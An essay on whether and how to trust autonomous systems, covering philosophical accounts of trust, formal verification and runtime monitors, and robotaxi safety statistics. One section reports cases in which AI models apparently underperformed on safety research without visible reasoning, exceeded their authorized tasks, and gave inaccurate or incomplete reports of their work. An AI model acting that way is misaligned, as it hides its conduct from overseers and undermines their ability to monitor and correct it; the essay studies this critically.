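Some philosophers think this search is misguided because trust is the wrong attitude to take towards a machine. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI technology itself as well as its makers. The paper compares three accounts of trust, all of which require someone to have confidence in another party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. The rational account adds only a prediction that the party will perform. The affective account also requires the party to act out of goodwill and be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. The normative account requires the party to respond to what it ought to do and to be a proper target of blame if it fails.

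Ryan argues that AI satisfies only the rational account, and that this account describes reliance, not trust. His main test is the difference between betrayal and disappointment. People who trust a friend with a secret feel betrayed if he tells it, but a broken lift only disappoints them. Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's imaginary robot chauffeur, which refuses to go through a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach hospital. Tavani feels let down but accepts that the robot couldn't have acted otherwise, given its programming, so it would be unfair to say that it betrayed him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that AI systems in medicine can be reliable but not trustworthy.

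Ryan thinks the choice of words has practical consequences. If people call a machine trustworthy, they may imagine that it cares about them, and its makers may more easily shift blame onto it. He would speak of "reliable AI" and reserve the word "trust" for the people and organisations that build and use it.

Mark Coeckelbergh defends trust in machines by suggesting that people can have a "quasi-trust" in artefacts that appear to them as something like other persons. Ryan answers that this is misplaced trust. Buechner and Tavani also defend trust in machines, arguing that people already trust mixed networks of humans and software, such as eBay. Ryan replies that eBay's customers trust the company and its staff, and only rely on its algorithms. He seems right, since a customer who has been cheated complains to the company.

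A stronger reply is that trust need not involve goodwill. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that people trust an AI when they hold certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. But good performance alone does not secure that trust, which also depends on military organisation, leadership and the purpose for which commanders use the system. Lee and See's definition also allows for trust in machines, so much of the dispute is about what the word "trust" means.

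One of Ryan's own examples suggests that motives matter even to people who no longer expect goodwill. An employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan, following the philosopher Nancy Potter, says that the women can rely on him but not trust him. But those who know his motive can tell that he would probably behave worse where nobody could report him, while a colleague who has seen only his good record could not. Knowing his motive helps them anticipate how he would act in a new situation, even though he bears them no goodwill. Roff and Danks want soldiers to have this kind of knowledge about autonomous weapons, and they too deny that such weapons are moral agents. "Reliable AI" is less helpful for anticipating new situations, because Ryan bases judgements of reliability on past performance.

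Goodwill does add something that a list of priorities lacks, because a comrade who cares about a wounded soldier will look for ways to help that nobody taught her, whereas a machine may have no priority that covers the case. Ryan's point about blame also still holds under the new definition. If a weapon kills the wrong person, knowing its priorities may explain the death, but someone still has to answer for it. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland observes that people who talk about trust in AI accept some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers usually ask how humans can control it.

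### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A further objection is that, even if machines have reasons worth knowing, the reason a system gives may not be what determined its action. A belief-desire-intention agent uses its stored goal to select a plan, so a faithful display of that goal is good evidence of why it acted. A large language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, but the same network produces this text, and nothing guarantees that the text includes what determined the action.

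InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that OpenAI's researchers also noticed the model doing poor work on safety research. In a test with otherwise matched coding tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as work on capabilities. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and thinks the model may have found the tasks dubious without openly refusing. Whether or not the model was following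 a strategy, a supervisor who read its reasoning would usually have missed what was affecting its work.

Other events of 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet reliably give learned systems the dispositions they intend. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult work. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI did release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz notes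 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These systems work on computers and carry no weapons, and OpenAI caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Still, customers want persistence, and the tests suggest that it can lead an agent to exceed its authority.

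If a system's own account is unreliable, people have to learn its dispositions by other means. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. This resembles the close familiarity with a system that Roff and Danks wanted handlers to have, except that the evaluators can also look inside the model.

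## The view that trust requires proof and enforced limits

Many engineers would rather have a proof than a prediction or a statement of values. They want to show mathematically that an autonomous system cannot choose certain harmful actions, and to add a mechanism that enforces its limits while it runs. People could then depend on a robotaxi without predicting its path through a junction or knowing what it prioritizes.

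Supporters of this view begin with the limits of testing. A test shows what a system does in one situation, and no test programme can cover every combination of factors. A proof covers a whole class of cases at once. For example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even holds for every pair, including pairs that no one has ever written down. A proof about a machine likewise covers every situation in which its assumptions hold, even those no one has thought of. Formal verification uses such mathematical methods to check a system against a precise specification.

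### Checking every decision an agent could make

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies formal verification to the part of a machine that makes its decisions. Many robots and vehicles combine a control system, which handles continuous work such as holding a speed, with an agent that makes the larger choices a human operator would otherwise make. In the designs the paper studies, this is a belief-desire-intention agent, so a checking tool can inspect its beliefs and goals.

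They verify the agent by itself because they think nobody can exhaustively verify a machine together with the world around it, and that a detailed model of the world tends to obscure its assumptions from the people who rely on it.

The engineers first work out what information can reach the agent from outside. Suppose a simplified robotaxi receives four yes-or-no reports: the light is red, an officer is present, the officer is waving the car on, and someone is in the car's path. These have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. A model checker tries all of them at every step, without assuming which are likely, and includes contradictory ones, such as a report that the officer is waving when no officer is reported present. It records each state the program reaches and stops when further steps lead to no new ones. If some sequence of reports makes the agent break a rule, the checker gives the engineers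 that sequence so they can find the fault.

The rule itself concerns the agent's beliefs. An engineer with a perfect model of the world would want to prove

□ ¬bad,

where □ stands for "at every future moment" and ¬ for "not", so that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues prove

□ B ¬bad,

where B stands for "the agent believes". In practice, this means that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe.

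In The Conversation, Michael Winikoff gives the example of a guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it knows another car is directly ahead. If low sun hides the other car from the camera, the system doesn't know about it and may accelerate into it, and the proof will still be correct. Dennis and colleagues have a similar rule for a rescue robot. If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them. A robot that wrongly believes the person is free satisfies this rule and may leave.

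Vassev and Hinchey objected that model checking cannot cover behaviour nobody foresaw. This is partly answered by the fact that the proof removes uncertainty about the agent's decisions, though not about the car's perception. Suppose a man in a horse costume steps into the road. No designer thought of him, but the agent will still receive one of the sixteen combinations, and the engineers have already checked what it does in each. The car will stop if it detects someone in its path, but it may drive on if it perceives the road as empty.

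A proof also covers only the kinds of report that the designers provided. Engineers could prove that a car with no input for police officers always stops at a red light, but the car would still fail validation.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker, Agent Java PathFinder, that examines the code the agent will run instead of a simplified model of it. It does this before the system goes into operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training can judge whether these are the properties they wanted.

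### A monitor and a simple backup

Engineers cannot treat every controller this way. A large neural network that steers a car may be too complex to verify, but it may also drive better than anything they could verify. Runtime assurance lets them use it within limits. The usual arrangement works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor compares the state of the vehicle with a limit, such as the distance it needs to stop.
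3. A switching rule hands control to a backup while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.
4. The backup carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. The neural network can propose anything, provided it cannot bypass the monitor. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, make this a condition of any safety claim and add that the robot must still have enough information, time and control to take a safe action.

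For a car, the monitor needs the stopping distance

d = vr + v²/(2b),

where v is the speed, r is the reaction time before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration that the brakes achieve. The car covers vr before it starts to slow down and v²/(2b) while braking. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this gives 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. The monitor should therefore switch to the backup before the clear distance ahead falls below 26.25 metres, with a little extra for the distance the car travels between checks. The formula doesn't depend on what the obstacle is. A mattress or a cow will do, as long as the sensors register that something is there, and this makes the method well suited to objects that nobody listed.

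But the formula does depend on the road. If the surface is slippery and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres. A monitor set for 6 m/s² does not intervene until 26.25 metres remain, which is 18.75 metres too late. The car hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though the monitor, the switching rule and the brakes all worked as designed.

The designers could always assume braking of 3 m/s², but this would make the car slower on good roads too. With 26.25 metres clear ahead, its top speed would fall from 15 m/s to about 11 m/s. That would still be too fast for ice, where braking of 1 m/s² would give a stopping distance of 120 metres from 15 m/s.

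A backup can also cause harm. Tsai and colleagues describe a test in which a controller that ignored how liquid moves stopped a robot arm carrying water in 0.73 seconds. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that took the liquid into account needed 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. A monitor that relies on the gentler stop has to intervene earlier, which it can do only if it has data showing that the cup is full.

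### Proofs and physical machines

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and Cardoso organised, draws on 11 case studies. One is a robot for removing debris from orbit. A service spacecraft has to find a good place to grip a spent rocket motor, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision.

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, set out to verify existing grasping software. They wrote 20 requirements. For example, the camera must stay at least 0.5 metres from the target, and the arm must pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. They put each requirement into a restricted form of English that a NASA tool translates into logic. They then modelled the components that filter the camera's data and choose the grip, and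 proved that these met their requirements.

Eight of the requirements also had monitors. A monitor gives weaker assurance than a proof because it checks only what has happened so far. If the rule is that the camera's data must never be empty, the monitor can report a violation as soon as one empty set arrives, but until the run ends it can otherwise report only that no violation has occurred yet. These monitors read log files after each run, so they could detect a fault but not prevent it.

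Farrell and colleagues ran the system in a simulator and on a physical test rig, and deliberately introduced faults to see whether the monitors would detect them, which they did. But *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that in the physical tests, some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limitations of real hardware. The proofs could not have revealed this, because they covered a translation of the software, not the physical gripper. The proof tool also works with numbers of unlimited precision, whereas a robot's computer rounds them.

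One entry in the list of requirements says in English that the software must generate several candidate grips, but the formal version requires only that the number of candidates be at least zero, which is true even if the software generates none. This mistake may have done no harm here, because another requirement calls for an error message when no suitable grip exists. Still, a proof of the formal version would not show whether the robot had several grips to choose from.

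A project on nuclear inspection relies more on enforced limits. A small robot drives itself through areas that contain radioactive material and takes pictures, so people aren't exposed to the radiation. An intelligent safety system runs in parallel with the robot's controller. The two must be physically separate and independent so that one fault is less likely to disable both. The workshop's participants still consider acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear plants an open problem.

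In a simulated warehouse, another team used a monitor to check that an overhead robot kept a minimum distance from a human worker, a limit taken from standards for robots that work beside people. A minimum distance is much easier to write down than most duties, but the team has not yet reproduced the result in a working factory.

The workshop found the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit a machine's surroundings, tasks and contact with people. Its roadmap places certified systems that combine learned components with explicit reasoning more than 20 years away. The participants also warn that a badly constrained machine may be safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

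### Adapting outside the design domain

A proof completed before deployment usually assumes that the system will stay within its operational design domain (ODD). *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SAVE, that repeats part of the verification while the system runs. The paper's example is an autonomous ship sailing among crewed vessels of two types.

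Before deployment, engineers divide the design domain into situations. In the ship example, a situation combines the density of type A vessels nearby (none, low or high), the density of type B vessels (the same three values) and the shortest time to a collision (short or long), which gives 18 situations. Tests provide the probability that the ship moves from each situation to another or to a failure. A model checker uses these probabilities to calculate whether the ship meets its safety requirements from each situation. A situation's criticality score is the amount by which the ship misses a requirement when it starts there. If the required probability of success is 0.96 and the ship achieves 0.85 from some situation, that situation scores 0.11.

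At sea, the method updates the probabilities using what the ship encounters. If a requirement no longer holds, SAVE finds the situation with the worst score and changes the model so that the ship goes no further from there, which in practice means a crash stop. It then recalculates the scores and repeats until every requirement holds or it reaches a limit on how many situations it may exclude.

Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on 20 variants of a simplified model, each with random disturbances to represent changes such as other vessels moving faster than expected. A ship with a fixed controller violated at least one requirement in every variant. SAVE removed the violations in 14. In the other six, it found no acceptable controller within its limit of four excluded situations.

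Vázquez and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the requirements were very lenient. One required the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations to stay below 0.95. A ship with a 5.8% chance of a near-collision in each situation would pass, because 1 − 0.942⁵⁰ is just under 0.95. The 14 successes show that the method can restore a stated requirement, though this one allows too much risk for passengers to accept.

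Stopping also counts as safe in the model. Once SAVE has blocked a situation, no route leads from there to a collision, although in reality another vessel can run into a stopped ship. The disturbances changed only how likely the ship was to move between situations already in the model. A drifting container that the ship's sensors missed would not appear in it. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its design domain.

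### False assumptions and duties that resist specification

The most serious objection to relying on proof is that its assumptions tend to fail in the situations that cause concern. A situation often surprises designers because it breaks an assumption they didn't notice they were making. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for AI that controls robots and other physical machines, accepts that testing and verification give only partial guarantees under bounded assumptions. Worn sensors, unfamiliar surroundings or changes in how people behave can break those assumptions after deployment.

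Tsai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that has to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path on which its arm touches nothing, and a monitor correctly confirms that the arm keeps its distance from the pitcher. The cord still drags the pitcher to the floor, because the limit that the monitor enforces doesn't cover the cord.

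Some evidence suggests that wrong limits are a bigger problem than weak enforcement. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that used its camera to identify areas to avoid and then kept out of them. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place. Thirty trials of one robot are a small sample, but the result is to be expected, since enforcing a boundary is a well-defined calculation, while choosing one requires understanding the scene.

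Proof also requires an exact specification, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise. Engineers can write exact rules about the brightness of individual pixels, but those rules don't refer to humans. To prove that a car never drives at a pedestrian, they would need an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. With that definition, they would have little need for a neural network to find pedestrians. In practice, they usually prove something about how the car responds to the label "pedestrian" and rely on the network to apply the label correctly.

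Other duties are hard to specify even when perception works. Winikoff imagines a system that looks after an old person with dementia who wants to go for a walk but isn't safe outside alone. The system could open the door, keep it shut or tell someone. Safety may matter more than the person's freedom, and calling a relative may be best, but the person's privacy limits whom the system may call. A programmer could write a rule for this case, but the rule would give the wrong answer in a case involving a kitchen fire or a daughter whom the person has asked not to see. The workshop's participants similarly compare avoiding collisions with pedestrians to politely letting people pass when the local culture expects it.

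Requirements also change. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, note that most conventional processes assume engineers can define a system's requirements completely and precisely before it goes into operation. This assumption is much more reasonable for a lift than for a robot that keeps learning or a driverless taxi in a city that changes its traffic rules.

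### Monitoring the assumptions

Defenders of this view reply that a system can monitor its assumptions as well as its actions. Chance and colleagues report the argument that proof before deployment is intractable for complex, highly automated systems, so some verification has to happen at runtime. Zheng and colleagues want systems to keep checking whether their operating assumptions and safety conditions still apply. If an assumption fails, the system could restrict itself to a smaller area, ask a person for help or hand over to a more cautious controller.

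On the slippery road, for example, the car could estimate the grip from the way its wheels slip and update b. If it found that b had fallen to 3 m/s², the monitor would switch at 45 metres and the car would stop in time. But the estimate also depends on assumptions. The car may have little information about the grip until it brakes, and a patch of oil twenty metres ahead doesn't affect the wheels yet. Engineers could monitor the estimate too, and then the monitor of the estimate, but at some point they have to rely on something that nothing else checks.

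Runtime monitoring therefore cannot make a conditional guarantee unconditional, but the extra monitor is still useful. A car that detects rain and cold is safer than one that always assumes a dry road, even if oil on the road can still cause either to fail.

Defenders also reply that guarantees are worth having even when they leave most of a system's behaviour uncovered. A proof about the agent's decisions cannot ensure that the robotaxi detects the officer, but it can rule out a case in which the car detects her in its path and decides to drive at her. Engineers who investigate a collision can then concentrate on perception and control. Dennis and colleagues also try to make the proof's assumptions about the world as explicit as possible, so that users know what they are relying on, which a long record of uneventful trips would not show them.

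Designers can also choose limits that still help when an assumption is wrong. If the monitor is set for braking of 6 m/s² and the road allows only 3 m/s², the car needs v²/12 metres more than planned to stop, where v is its speed in m/s. At 15 m/s the shortfall is 18.75 metres, but at 5 m/s it is only about 2 metres, which a modest safety margin would cover. A speed limit therefore protects people from unidentified errors about the road, and a car can enforce it without recognising anything around it. This kind of guarantee is most useful for slow vehicles in simple surroundings.

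But few people would ride in a robotaxi that never exceeded 5 m/s. Anyone who wants it to go faster has to decide how much to rely on the assumptions about grip and perception, and the proof doesn't give the probability that they are true. Engineers can estimate that probability only by measuring how often roads are slicker than the monitor assumes and how often cameras miss a pedestrian.

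## The view that trust is earned by a measured safety record

Some researchers and regulators would judge autonomous systems by counting how often they harm people over a large amount of real use. Airline passengers already judge autopilots in a similar way. Most have never seen a proof about an autopilot and couldn't say what it prioritizes, but they board because airliners very rarely crash. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did for patients.

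This method works without a list of the unforeseen situations. A car that has driven 271 million miles has met a situation that arises once in 10 million miles about 27 times. It has probably never met one that arises once in a billion miles. But if there are 10,000 kinds of situation that rare, the car has met them roughly 2,700 times in total, and its injury count includes any injuries that resulted. The record therefore measures how much harm these situations cause together, though it can't be used to predict how the car would handle a particular kind.

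Supporters also make a moral argument. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, and robotaxis covering the same miles would injure 200. If the city bans robotaxis because some of those 200 injuries would be bizarre, it accepts 800 extra injuries a year. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video.

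### Waymo's published comparison

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest public safety record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the number of Waymo crashes by treating the human rate as exact.

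| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

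Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Still, several choices affect the result.

Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those rows than they should.

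Researchers also have to count the same thing for robotaxis and human drivers. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A robotaxi fleet records each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Using the number of crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate and could make a safe fleet look dangerous.

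Location has a larger effect. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights the human figures by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. The weighting is reasonable, but it does not account for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

### Independent and insurance-based studies

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent check by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research organisation. They collected 977 incidents that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and discarded those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a person was driving the self-driving car. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe"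 for 22%.

Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower (95% interval, 68% to 89%).

The overall figures agree well with Waymo's, but the figures for individual cities vary more. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes of all severities than human drivers, and in Austin they had 3% more, though the Austin sample was small. Teoh and colleagues had only three cyclist crashes in their data, so they could not tell whether Waymo was much safer for cyclists than human drivers or considerably more dangerous. Waymo's later figure for cyclists is much stronger evidence, because it is based on nine injury crashes where human drivers would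 have had 65.

The human benchmarks also differ. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The studies cover different years, and Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% by one method and 76% by the other.

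Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its cars, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

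These benchmarks are human averages that include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. City officials who want to know what robotaxis will do to injury figures should use such an average, because those drivers are on the city's roads. But a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a comparison with her own driving, which the published rates don't provide.

### What the record shows about deaths

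Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its cars reduce deaths. Its "serious injury or worse" category combines deaths with serious injuries.

Deaths are hard to study because fatal crashes are rare. In the institute's figures, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33).

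At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the 95% interval for their rate would still include the human rate. They have been in at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The case shows that a simple count of deaths is a poor measure of a robotaxi's driving.

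Simulation offers indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths in the kinds of crashes human drivers already have, but it can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample included none.

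### How much use a claim requires

A record without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is

e^(−λn).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a spotless record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

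If a system runs for 3,000 hours without failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours. An early Swiss Re study found no bodily injury claims against Waymo in 3.8 million miles. At the same confidence level, this ruled out a rate above about 0.8 claims per million miles. It couldn't rule out occasional claims, and a later study of 25.3 million miles found some.

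Regulators ask for far lower failure rates in the most critical aircraft systems. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without failure. Running continuously, one unit would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand units would take about 34 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Americans suffered about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough, and it has driven most of them in the last two years. But one death raises the requirement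 to about 435 million miles, even if the robotaxi wasn't to blame.

The 275-million-mile requirement also depends on the benchmark. At the institute's rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, about 136 million miles would be enough. Even a car twice as safe as the average American driver would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death.

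### Why fixing faults doesn't shorten the test

Finding and repairing enough faults to make a system extremely reliable can take impractically long, even if engineers can predict its future safety from how quickly it has improved. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, showed this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input dropped from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its faults. If that trend continued, the program would fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions after programmers had removed 23 faults. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing.

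Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure the failure rate of one version much more easily than that of the whole system. Butler and Finelli reply that the calculation depends on independence, which nobody can establish without running the full test. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Unforeseen situations seem especially likely to cause such failures, because a situation that one team didn't think of may not have occurred to the others.

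More modest claims are practical to test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a system for shutting down a nuclear reactor that had to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. That was enough because the plant had other protection. To claim this failure rate with 99% confidence, the operator needed 4,603 simulated demands without failure, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ is about 0.01.

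Littlewood and Wright then asked how much more testing a system needs if it fails during the test and engineers repair it. Repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure came early, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor. By their calculation, if the system fails on the first demand, the repaired version must pass another 6,634 in a row. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, it must pass 5,635, and after one on the 4,602nd, only 2,033. These figures assume that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault.

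By the same mathematics, if testers start with no idea how reliable a system is, and it then passes n demands in a row, the probability that it will pass another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point in 1993. A robot that has worked for a year without a dangerous failure would therefore have only about an even chance of another such year, unless there is other evidence that it is safe.

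Unsafe systems are much easier to identify than safe ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested. These results showed, without millions of miles of driving, that the software was unfit for public roads.

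### New software, new places and new kinds of harm

A safety record shows how a particular system performed under particular conditions, and a robotaxi company keeps changing both. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software and hardware versions in one comparison. It points out that researchers commonly do the same for other safety technology, that most of its miles are recent, and that separating them by version would leave too few miles in each group.

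That describes the problem fairly but doesn't solve it. Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury. By the 3/n rule, its rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.21. The new version may well be safer than the old one, but its own record doesn't yet show that it is safer than a human driver. A mistake in an update also reaches every car that installs it, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same mistake at once.

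New cities raise a similar difficulty. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, so a count of zero is weak evidence. Evidence on less severe crashes accumulates faster, and Waymo had already reported statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has yet to operate, or for other companies. They couldn't calculate crash rates for those companies because only Waymo publishes enough data on its mileage.

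The record leaves out freeways, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites. A passenger who relied on the published reduction during a freeway trip was relying on evidence from surface streets.

An average can also improve while a new kind of harm appears. In 2023, a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company. The Cruise car dragged her, probably injuring her further. Suppose robotaxis prevent 800 injuries a year but cause 20 of this sort. Most people would still choose the robotaxis, but they would also want engineers to find and fix the cause of the 20, and the overall rate wouldn't show that there was a problem.

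Some harm never enters the record. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches one of its cars. If a cyclist swerves around a robotaxi that has stopped in an odd place and a van hits her, Waymo doesn't count the crash. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it leaves out more of the harm that robotaxis cause if they stop in odd places more often than people do. The record also leaves out the death of a patient whose ambulance was delayed by a stationary robotaxi.

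Another weakness of the 3/n rule is that it assumes hours are independent. An earthquake would put every robotaxi in a city into an unfamiliar situation at the same time, and millions of miles driven on ordinary days don't count as separate trials of that event.

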